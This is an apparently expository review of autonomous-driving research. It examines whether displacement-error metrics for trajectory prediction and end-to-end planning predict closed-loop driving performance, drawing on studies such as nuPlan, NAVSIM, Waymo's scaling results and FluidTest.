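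These percentages describe shifts in a correlation coefficient. A perfect measure of error would have a correlation of −1 with the driving score. With RVO, recorded ADE was 1.00 away from that, and measuring ADE during the drives removed 0.77 of the distance. With DESPOT, it removed 1.16 out of 1.65. The reported shifts imply these correlations:

| Measure | With RVO | With DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
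| ADE on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE during the drives | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With only eight predictors, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level. Only ADE measured during the drives with the RVO planner meets that threshold. For the same planner, minADE on recordings correlates almost as strongly, so scoring only the best of several forecasts removes nearly as much of the disparity as measuring error in a closed loop. Because these effects overlap, the 77.0% can't be read as one cause's share of a total, with the other causes making up the rest.

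The direction of cause is also unclear, because poor driving could itself raise the prediction error. If the ego vehicle brakes abruptly, the agents around it may stop or swerve, which makes them harder to forecast. ADE measured during the drives is also of limited use for choosing a predictor, because anyone who has run the drives already has the driving results.

### Computing time

DESPOT runs the predictor repeatedly during each search, so with a slow predictor it can consider fewer futures before it has to act. To measure this effect, Tran and colleagues ran the simulation in real time and then slowed it to give the planner 10 or 30 times as long for each step. The table gives the time for one forecast and the driving score with DESPOT.

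| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 0.014 s | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
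| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Social nearest neighbours | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the two models that need almost no computation scored clearly higher than the others. With 30 times as long to run, HiVT's score rose by 0.137 and constant velocity's by only 0.008, so most of HiVT's disadvantage came from being slow. Even with the extra time, neither of the networks that use the map scored higher than constant velocity. The LSTM did, by 0.005, but with 50 random scenarios each, that difference could easily be chance.

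The size of this effect depends on the hardware and on how often the planner needs a forecast. RVO runs the predictor once per time step, so its results did not depend on the time allowed. The neural predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues tested took between 19 and 60 milliseconds per forecast on a data-centre graphics card, well within the simulation's 100-millisecond steps. A production vehicle usually has less computing power.

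Zabolotnii and colleagues ran their pedestrian predictors on a laptop alongside the rest of the driving software and required predictions within 0.4 seconds. MUSE-VAE could not produce ten forecasts in that time, and GATraj had to run without the part that models interactions between pedestrians. Leaderboards don't reflect these limits, because entrants have unlimited time for each scene.

They also adopted Tran and colleagues' idea of measuring error continually instead of once per scene. But they replayed sensor data from a route the car had already driven, so no pedestrian could react to a forecast. Their score includes the errors that build up from imperfect detection and tracking, but not the dynamics gap.

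### The same predictors with two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues tested more recent predictors in nuPlan, on 50 scenes of 15 seconds each. They chose scenes where the ego vehicle's path crossed or joined another agent's and the two would have arrived at nearly the same time. If the distances to the shared point are d₁ and d₂, and the speeds are v₁ and v₂, the difference in arrival times is

|d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂|

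A scene qualified if, at some moment, the two vehicles' times to reach the crossing point differed by 3 seconds or less. For example, if the oncoming car is 20 m from the crossing point, the ego vehicle is 40 m from it, and both travel at 10 m/s, the difference is 2 seconds.

One of the planners, MPCC, uses only the most probable mode. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner, which makes separate plans for different modes but starts them all the same way. At the junction, it might slow slightly, ready to brake if the other car turns left or continue if it goes straight.

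The comparison covered full and "mini" versions of three neural predictors, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot. It also included kinematic predictors, which extend an agent's current motion without a map, and an "oracle" that supplied the recorded future. The minADE columns give the error on the benchmarks used for training and the error during the simulated drives.

| Predictor | minADE, benchmarks | minADE, simulation | Score with MPCC | Score with RBMPCC | Scenes with a collision, RBMPCC |
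|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 1 of 50 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 2 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 1 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 4 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 m | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Kinematic, six modes | 2.23 m | 1.52 m | 0.697 | 0.748 | 2 |

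(The driving scores in the last row are for kinematic prediction in general. A single constant-velocity forecast had errors of 3.89 m and 2.93 m.)

Of the learned predictors, MTR-Mini led to the best driving with the contingency planner, although it has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a higher benchmark error. But the test had only 50 scenes, so the gap between their collision rates, 2% and 8%, comes from three scenes. Each collision that the ego vehicle causes also sets that scene's score to zero, so three such scenes can change the average by about 0.05, more than MTR-Mini's lead of 0.032.

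The larger models lost their advantage in accuracy on nuPlan's validation recordings, which none of the predictors had trained on. MTR and MTR-Mini both had a minADE of 0.64 m, and both Wayformers had 0.57 m. This makes the smaller models' driving results less surprising. In this case, errors on recordings from an unfamiliar source, which can be measured without simulation, were a better guide to driving than errors on the benchmarks.

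Wayformer's error rose from 0.50 m on the benchmarks to 0.57 m on the nuPlan recordings and 0.87 m in the simulated scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the agents' recorded paths in simulation, so the last increase can't come from agents reacting to the ego vehicle. They attribute it mainly to the harder scenes, though the ego vehicle's changed position may also have affected the predictor's input. The increase shows that leaderboard errors can be much lower than errors in the encounters that matter, but it doesn't measure the dynamics gap.

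Accuracy did matter at the extremes. With the contingency planner, the oracle scored best and the kinematic predictors scored worst. Among the six learned predictors, those with lower error during the drives also tended to score better, apart from MTR-Mini, but the rank correlation of 0.6 is not significant for six models. Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with this planner stayed about as good until the error in simulation reached roughly 1.3 m, which is far larger than the few centimetres between models at the top of a leaderboard.

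With the MPCC planner, kinematic prediction scored as well as MTR, although it had the highest collision rate, at 18%. Even with perfect forecasts, MPCC had collisions in 12% of scenes. Switching to a better planner raised MTR-Mini's score by 0.153, while the learned predictors' scores differed by only 0.060 with that planner. Some of MTR-Mini's improvement came from more cautious driving, since the ego vehicle's average speed fell from 9.2 to 8.2 m/s.

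### Forecasts that keep changing

When two modes are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the input can reverse their ranking and disrupt a planner that uses only the most probable one. Bouzidi and colleagues measured these switches with a temporal consistency score, which is the distance between two successive forecasts of an agent's position at the same future moment, divided by the agent's current speed. Lower scores mean steadier forecasts.

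The two AutoBots were the least steady, at 5.46 and 6.13, compared with 2.61 to 3.18 for the other neural predictors and just over 1 for the kinematic ones. The AutoBots also had the lowest scores with MPCC. Steadiness mattered less with the contingency planner, which already prepares for several modes.

Tran and colleagues had found only a weak relation between temporal consistency and driving with either planner. The two studies may disagree because their planners had different tasks. In SUMMIT, the planner set only the speed, and RVO kept no plan that a changed forecast could disrupt. MPCC chooses a whole path, and sudden changes in the forecast sometimes left it unable to settle on one. The evidence from nuPlan also rests mostly on two versions of one model, AutoBots. Both assigned lower probability density to the true path than the other neural predictors did, so their scores could be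 due to poor probabilities, unsteady forecasts, or both.

### Planners that don't use better forecasts

In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, perfect forecasts gave the best results with both planners. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) found in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* that this doesn't hold for some systems that combine prediction and planning. In three such systems, DTPP, GameFormer and DIPP, they replaced the forecasts for the ten nearest agents with either the agents' true futures or no forecast. When the simulated traffic could react, a vehicle's "true future" was its actual response to the ego vehicle's plan.

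Perfect forecasts did not improve the driving, either in ordinary nuPlan scenes or in interPlan, a set of rare and highly interactive scenes. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when given the correct forecast but avoided them when using its own inaccurate one. This may be because such a system learns to judge plans alongside its own noisy forecasts and is not trained with perfect ones.

Distelzweig and colleagues argue that the systems' main weakness was the set of paths they considered for the ego vehicle. In a scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned systems proposed one, so no forecast could have led to the right choice. PDM-Closed, a simple planner that follows its lane at various speeds and assumes that other agents keep a constant velocity, did better than many learned planners. Adding paths in neighbouring lanes improved it greatly in the interactive scenes. This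 improvement could hardly have been predicted from ADE, because it came from giving the ego vehicle more options rather than from better forecasts.

There is also evidence that better forecasts improve a system's plans. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined networks that have no separate predictor. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a network's internal signals where a nearby vehicle would be 1 to 4 seconds later and where the ego vehicle planned to go. When a network's forecast for the other vehicle was wrong, they changed the signals to encode the correct one. The plan they then decoded was often safer. For example, a plan that had wrongly curved away from a car driving alongside became straight.

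The experiment changes the forecast directly, so it is better evidence of cause than a correlation between models, but it measures the plan decoded from the network, not a completed drive. Jeon and colleagues also found that in near-collisions, the networks registered the critical vehicle too late, even when their overall driving scores were good. Those late forecasts would hardly change an error averaged over all vehicles.

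A planner may also depend on a part of the forecast that displacement errors ignore. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) built a planner that keeps the ego vehicle out of the region where another agent will be with a given probability. If the forecast spread is too wide or has the wrong shape, the planner avoids space that is free. They compared two predictors with the same basic network, Trajectron++ and HAICU. HAICU also accounts for how sure the perception module is about each agent's type.

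On a dataset with these type probabilities, HAICU had a lower minADE over 3 seconds than Trajectron++, at 0.63 m compared with 0.72 m. The nuPlan data lack these probabilities, so HAICU lost its main advantage there. Its forecasts were still better calibrated, and it handled complex closed-loop scenes better. In one example, the ego vehicle stayed smoothly in its lane with HAICU but swerved hard with Trajectron++ to avoid badly calibrated forecasts.

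### Why larger errors can go with better driving

In the nuScenes scenarios of Da and colleagues, larger errors went with better driving for all three predictors. The separate correlations for efficiency, comfort and safety show where this result comes from:

| Correlation of ADE with | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Discomfort | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
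| Collisions | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Overall driving score | +0.34 | +0.37 | +0.40 |

The effect is almost entirely on efficiency and comfort. The correlation with collisions is close to zero, so the results are weak evidence that larger errors make driving safer.

Faster traffic on open roads could explain the links with both comfort and efficiency, because the ego vehicle rarely has to brake there. Scene difficulty alone would have the opposite effect, because a scene that is hard to forecast should also be hard to drive through.

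Larger errors can go with better driving scores even when accuracy helps. For example, predictor A might have an error of 0.5 m and a driving score of 0.6 at a slow junction, and an error of 2 m and a score of 0.9 on an open road. Predictor B might have an error of 1 m and a score of 0.5 at the junction, and an error of 3 m and a score of 0.8 on the road. A is more accurate and drives better in both places, but each predictor has both its larger error and its better score on the open road. Da and colleagues likewise calculated their correlations for each predictor separately.

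Da and colleagues' combined score has a weak positive correlation with driving performance (0.18 to 0.27), but this doesn't show that more diverse forecasts help. Spread alone had a correlation of −0.59 for MTR and Wayformer and +0.61 for AutoBot. The combined score also rises with the estimated probability that the scene is critical, even if the forecasts stay the same, because a higher probability gives more weight to the spread and subtracts less of the error. When Da and colleagues removed the network that estimates this probability, the correlation was no longer consistently positive, so much of it may come from how the network sorts scenes.

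The contingency planner in nuPlan gives a better reason to value diverse forecasts. In one scene, Wayformer's forecasts included a possible lane change by another vehicle, and the planner kept a braking plan ready. A planner that follows only the most probable mode would not use the extra forecast.

### Waymo's scaling results

The strongest evidence in favour of displacement errors comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025). They had a training dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 versions of one network, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of training compute spanning more than a factor of 100.

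Baniodeh and colleagues found that as compute increased, the training loss, minADE and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation all fell. They concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

For the closed-loop test, they briefly trained each network further to plan a route for the ego vehicle. Every 0.1 seconds, the network sampled 128 possible paths, and a program chose one that was close to the others on average, with some preference for progress. They adjusted this preference so that all the networks drove about equally assertively. The simulated scenarios lasted 30 seconds and included both replayed agents and agents that could react.

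A scenario counted as a failure if the ego vehicle caused a collision, made much more progress than the human driver had, or made much less. The two progress conditions measure similarity to human driving, as minADE does. A network that imitates people better should therefore improve on both minADE and the failure rate, even if it is no better at avoiding crashes. The published trend combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how much collisions fell.

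Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Bouzidi and colleagues to their more controlled comparison. Earlier studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training goals, any of which could affect driving without affecting error in the same way. Waymo's study changed only the scale of one design. A developer who enlarges a network and sees its minADE fall therefore has some reason to expect better driving. The study is much weaker evidence for choosing between two unrelated predictors whose errors differ by a few centimetres on a leaderboard, and it didn't test predictors that pass their forecasts to a separate planner.

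The researchers also warn that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a mathematical law for minADE or closed-loop failures. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) goes further, saying the closed-loop trend suggests that real-world driving can improve with more data and compute. That is plausible, but all the failures in the study happened in simulation.

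### Training in simulation

A network trained only on recordings always starts from a position that a human driver reached. When it drives, its small errors carry it to positions it never saw in training, where its next errors may be larger. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, address this by letting the network act during training. The network forecasts the ego vehicle's path, a simulator carries out the first 2 seconds, and the network forecasts again from where the vehicle ends up. Training then corrects the network towards the recorded path. In their main version, half of the surrounding agents replay their recorded paths and half react to the ego vehicle.

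They compared this network with one trained only on recordings, using 6-second drives among replayed agents. The table gives the collision rate in percent for different intervals between forecasts. DeepScenario is a set of drone recordings of busy junctions.

| Time between forecasts | nuScenes, recordings only | nuScenes, with simulation | DeepScenario, recordings only | DeepScenario, with simulation |
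|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 2 s | 2.49 | 2.18 | 3.19 | 1.33 |
| 1 s | 2.74 | 2.00 | 10.13 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.10 | 14.04 | 5.81 |

When the networks made a new forecast every second, training in simulation cut collisions by 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% on DeepScenario. When they made a single forecast for the whole 6 seconds, as on a leaderboard, the networks trained with and without simulation performed almost equally. On nuScenes, the two stayed equally close to the recorded path at every forecast interval, so displacement error would not have revealed the difference in collisions.

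Most of the gain on nuScenes came from training to recover from errors rather than from reactive traffic. At the 1-second interval, training among replayed agents alone lowered the collision rate from 2.74% to 2.24%. The rate was 2.00% when half of the agents were reactive and 2.10% when all of them were.

In another comparison, lower error came with more collisions. Yadav and Meisen compared training that kept correcting the mode closest to the truth at the start with training that chose the closest mode again after each simulated stretch. With a new forecast every 2 seconds, keeping the same mode lowered minADE from 1.28 m to 1.11 m but led to 24% more collisions. At intervals of 1 second or less, keeping the same mode reduced both minADE and collisions.

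These networks forecast the ego vehicle's own path, which the vehicle then follows, so the results don't directly show what would happen if a predictor of other agents were trained in the same way. The same kind of mismatch could arise there, because that predictor's forecasts also help create the situations in which it is later used.

### How the simulated traffic behaves

Closed-loop results also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. nuPlan's rule-based agents follow a simple model that keeps them a safe distance from the car in front. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a junction scene in which one of these cars always forced its way through, regardless of the ego vehicle. The car yielded when the researchers replaced the rule-based agents with a network trained on recorded driving.

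They then tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic. On a set of hard scenes, PDM-Closed, a simple lane-following planner, scored 75.19 out of 100 among rule-based agents and 67.33 among learned ones. The path the human driver had taken scored 68.80 and 85.85, so it did worse than the planner among rule-based agents and much better among learned ones.

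## Displacement error as a score for the vehicle's own plan

End-to-end driving systems use one trained network, instead of separate modules, to turn sensor data into a path for the ego vehicle. Researchers often grade this path with the formulas they use for forecasts of other agents, and treat the path a human driver took in the recording as the ground truth. On nuScenes, they usually report the "L2 error", the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions over the next 1, 2 and 3 seconds. They also report the share of plans that would have hit another road user.

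Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, explain why open-loop tests became common. In a closed-loop test, the simulator has to produce new camera images whenever the vehicle leaves the recorded path and decide how other agents respond, and both are hard to do realistically. An open-loop test needs only recordings of real traffic. It also suits networks that learn by imitating human drivers, because their training already reduces the distance from the human's path.

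### How a plan differs from a forecast

The oncoming car will do only one thing, so a forecast of anything else is wrong. But a plan that differs from the human driver's may be just as safe. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the junction at 10 m/s, and the human driver in the recording went straight through before the oncoming car arrived. Here are two other plans for the next 3 seconds:

| Plan | Distances from the human's path | ADE | FDE |
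|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 3 m/s² and let the car pass | 1.5, 6, 13.5 m | 7 m | 13.5 m |
| Keep speed but drift to the left | 0.5, 1, 1.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

The first plan is slow but safe. The second has a seventh of the error, but it puts a 1.8 m wide car nearly half a metre into the oncoming lane.

Small errors in a plan can also build up once the vehicle acts on it, but in an open-loop test every plan starts from the human driver's position. Suppose a network makes a new plan every half second, and each plan drifts 5 cm to the left in that time. The open-loop test records a 5 cm error half a second into each plan. If the vehicle follows these plans and the network doesn't correct the drift, the vehicle is 1 m off course after 10 seconds. If the plans drifted alternately left and right, the open-loop error would be the same, but the vehicle would stay in its lane.

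### Steering errors and driving success

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks with lower error on recorded driving also drive better. They trained 45 networks to choose a steering angle from a camera image, varying the training data, network depth and training method. Each network then attempted 25 trips in the CARLA simulator, in a town and weather absent from its training data. The networks controlled only the steering, so the researchers measured error in steering angle rather than position.

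The table shows how strongly each kind of error correlates with the share of trips completed. It covers the half of the models with the lowest errors.

| Error measure | Recordings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | forward camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | forward camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | forward and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | forward camera | 0.61 |
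| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | forward camera | 0.65 |

The side cameras point 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble what a vehicle sees when it has turned off course. The error on these images shows whether the network would steer back. Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula, and giving more weight to errors at high speed did not help.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar average errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The first network had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

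Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 versions of a newer end-to-end system, TransFuser. These versions controlled speed as well as steering, and drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score was the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Two measures that had worked fairly well in the 2018 study correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56.

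The final displacement error did better than both. The highest correlation, 0.69, came from a new measure that gives more weight to errors where the network is unsure. Aich and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output changed. The best earlier measure scored 0.08 lower, so displacement error reached at most about 0.61. Some of the 82 versions were only partly trained, and others drove with up to 30% of their units switched off. Such large differences in quality make a correlation easier to find, so displacement error would probably be less useful for choosing between finished systems.

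### Planning without cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) matched the best end-to-end systems on nuScenes with a small network that used no camera or lidar data. Its only input was 21 numbers describing the ego vehicle's four most recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based system.

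The command partly reveals the recorded path, because the researchers followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" if that path moved more than 2 m sideways in the next 3 seconds. The network's error was 0.35 m without the command, already slightly lower than VAD's, and 0.29 m with it.

Its plans collided somewhat more often than VAD's (0.19% of cases versus 0.14%), but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision test was also unreliable. It divided the road into half-metre cells, which made objects look larger than they were, so about 2% of the human driver's paths counted as collisions although the driver had hit nothing. The researchers call their network an "impractical toy" and present it as evidence against the test, not as a way to drive.

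Li and colleagues removed the past positions from the network's input, because a human driver had produced them, and still got an error of 0.35 m. They scored this network, which they called Ego-MLP, and several published systems with the same program. They also introduced a measure of the share of plans that cross the edge of the road.

| Planner | L2 error | Hits a road user | Crosses the road edge |
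|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

When VAD received blank images, it detected nothing, but its L2 error rose by only 9 cm. When it instead received half the actual speed, its error rose from 0.37 m to 3.19 m. VAD was relying mainly on the ego vehicle's motion, which is usually enough on nuScenes because the vehicle drives straight in 73.9% of the data.

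The road-edge measure separates Ego-MLP from the camera-based systems better than the L2 error does, but a planner can score well on it by barely moving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still, and the share of its plans that crossed the road edge fell to 1.23%.

Li and colleagues also found that a useful addition can make the average scores worse. They trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the map as well. On turns, which make up only about 13% of the test, the collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. On straight roads, it rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. The overall L2 error also rose, from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would have rejected the change even though it reduced collisions on turns.

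Researchers still report L2 error on nuScenes. In *PrismAD*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave the ego vehicle's motion out of the input so that the model can't use it as a shortcut. They also report results from NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic images in which a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle is in the ego vehicle's path.

| Planner | L2 error | Collisions, open loop | Collisions, NeuroNCAP |
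|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 0.61% | 88.6% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.21% | 92.5% |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m | 0.08% | 93.9% |
| PrismAD, built on SparseDrive | 0.59 m | 0.07% | 82.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.08% | 51.9% |
| PrismAD, built on DiffusionDrive | 0.55 m | 0.04% | 44.1% |

The planner with the lowest L2 error also collided least in the closed-loop test, so the error is somewhat informative. But the size of a difference in error is a poor guide to the difference in collisions. SparseDrive's error was 11 cm lower than VAD's, but it collided slightly more often. DiffusionDrive's error was only 4 cm lower than SparseDrive's, yet its collision rate was 42 percentage points lower. On a set of turning scenes from nuScenes, the gap in error between these two planners widened to 24 cm.

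The open-loop collision rates are even less informative here, because SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive both scored 0.08%. The human drivers in the nuScenes recordings avoided every collision, so a plan that stays close to the human's path will rarely hit anything.

### Opposite rankings in nuPlan

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. These planners receive a map and the true positions of other agents instead of camera images. The open-loop score is based on errors in position and heading over 8 seconds. Both this score and nuPlan's closed-loop score run from 0 to 100 in the paper, and higher is better.

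| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |
| Human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

Among the first six planners, the three with the highest open-loop scores have the three lowest closed-loop scores. PDM-Open, which has the highest open-loop score of any planner, is a small network that receives only the ego vehicle's recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users.

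The Intelligent Driver Model is the set of rules that also controls nuPlan's reactive traffic. It sets the acceleration to

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where v is the current speed, v₀ is the target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* is a safety margin. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ controls how gradually the vehicle approaches its target speed. On an empty road, the vehicle accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term grows and the vehicle slows down.

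Dauner and colleagues reduced the acceleration parameter a from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² and left the other rules unchanged. The open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while the closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. Because a multiplies the whole bracket in this formula, reducing it also makes the vehicle brake less. The plans then stay closer to a constant speed, which probably matches what the human driver did more closely but makes the vehicle respond less well to traffic.

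In one scenario, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human driver. It stayed on the road, but its open-loop score was low. PDM-Open planned to use the human's lane and got a high open-loop score, but in the closed-loop test its small errors built up until the vehicle left the road.

PDM-Hybrid shows how easily a developer can raise the open-loop score without improving the driving. It uses the plan from PDM-Closed for the first 2 seconds, then adjusts the later positions to resemble human driving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds before it receives a new plan, so the adjustment never affects the vehicle's motion. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which counted both scores.

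The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. PDM-Closed chooses its plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score, and it is built on the same driver model as the reactive traffic. So its lead over the human's recorded path is poor evidence that it drives better than a person. When the other agents replayed their recorded paths instead of reacting, PDM-Closed scored 93 and the human's path scored 94.

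### NAVSIM's simulated score

NAVSIM, a benchmark released in 2024, scores plans by their consequences without a full closed-loop simulation. It uses real camera and lidar data from nuPlan. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it keeps only scenes in which the vehicle's past motion is not enough to predict its future path, which rules out the shortcut that worked on nuScenes. The test set has about 12,000 such scenes.

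*BLUE* (2026) describes the procedure. The system sees the scene once and outputs a plan for the next 4 seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the vehicle along the plan, while the other agents follow their recorded paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

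NC measures whether the ego vehicle avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the vehicle keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP compares the vehicle's progress with that of PDM-Closed.

This score ranks the two plans at the junction more sensibly than displacement error does. If the braking plan is safe and comfortable but makes only 30% of the reference progress, it scores (5 + 2 + 1.5)/12 = 0.71. The plan that drifts to the left scores zero if it hits the oncoming car. But if the lane is empty for those 4 seconds, the same drift can score a full 1, because the formula has no term for staying in lane. The second version of NAVSIM adds terms for lane keeping, direction of travel and traffic lights. It also doesn't penalise a plan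 for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene.

*NAVSIM* (2024) reports that this score consistently correlated better with closed-loop driving in nuPlan than nuPlan's open-loop score did. That is partly because this score and nuPlan's closed-loop score measure many of the same things, such as collisions and progress. When Aich and colleagues tried the score in CARLA, where the other agents react, it correlated less well with driving than it had in nuPlan.

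A 4-second test with a single plan also can't show errors that build up as the vehicle replans. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the second version of NAVSIM partly addresses this by starting some tests from a position or angle that the human driver did not have. The network then has to recover from a small error, much as networks had to with the side cameras in the 2018 study.

### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

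The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, released in 2025, contains unusual and difficult scenes. For its main score, the Rater Feedback Score, human raters give several possible paths in each scene a score of up to 10, and a plan's result depends on how close it comes to those paths. A safe plan can therefore score well even if the human driver did something else.

The score still depends on distance. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show three plans that received the full 10 points but that they consider unsafe. In one scene, the human driver yielded to a cyclist on the left, but neither the top-rated path nor the plan did. In another, the human driver waited at a junction, while both the top-rated path and the plan moved slowly into it, towards crossing traffic. In the third, the top-rated path was a proper left turn, but the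 plan headed towards the edge of the road and still counted as close enough. The distance measure fails only in the third scene; in the first two, the researchers disagree with the raters about what is safe.

### FluidTest

Sun and colleagues propose a different test, FluidTest. Annotators look at camera images with the planner's and the human driver's paths drawn on them, and decide whether the planner's path poses a threat that the human's path did not, or answer "not sure". A set of AI models then assigns the threats to 32 types, which the researchers took from California's driver handbook, and people review the unclear cases.

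The researchers used the test to compare three planners on 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset. Poutine is built on a vision-language model, RAP is a more conventional end-to-end network, and VMA is the researchers' own planner.

| Planner | ADE over 5 seconds | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
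| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner with the lowest displacement error added threats most often, and the one with the highest error added them least. The difference between Poutine and RAP is about 21 scenes out of 151, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the threats were minor, though. About 30% of each planner's plans had a problem the researchers classify as poor driving quality, such as drifting sideways for no reason or moving too slowly.

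Three planners are too few to establish that lower displacement error goes with more threats. Even if the two were unrelated, ranking the planners by error and by threats would give exactly opposite orders one time in six. Their errors also differ by only 18 cm, or about 7%, so the result can't be extended to planners that are much less accurate. Poutine's developers had not released their code, so Sun and colleagues tested their own version of the planner, which scored similarly to the original on Waymo's benchmark.

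The labels are another limitation. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project. These three gave the same answer in 79% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The other two were less consistent, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training. The researchers told annotators to mark every plausible future risk, so a more relaxed annotator would have found fewer threats. They also removed scenes where the future was clearly uncertain, so the test leaves out many of the situations in which several plans could be reasonable.

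Within one planner's output, plans with larger displacement errors did tend to add more threats. Error measured over 5 seconds predicted threats better than error measured over 3 seconds, because many mistakes, such as ending up in the wrong lane, become visible only later in the plan. Very large errors were the most reliable warning. A developer could therefore use displacement error to find the scenes where a planner most needs checking, even if it is a poor way to choose between planners. Displacement error was better for this purpose than the Rater Feedback Score, where 40% of the highest-rated plans still added a threat.

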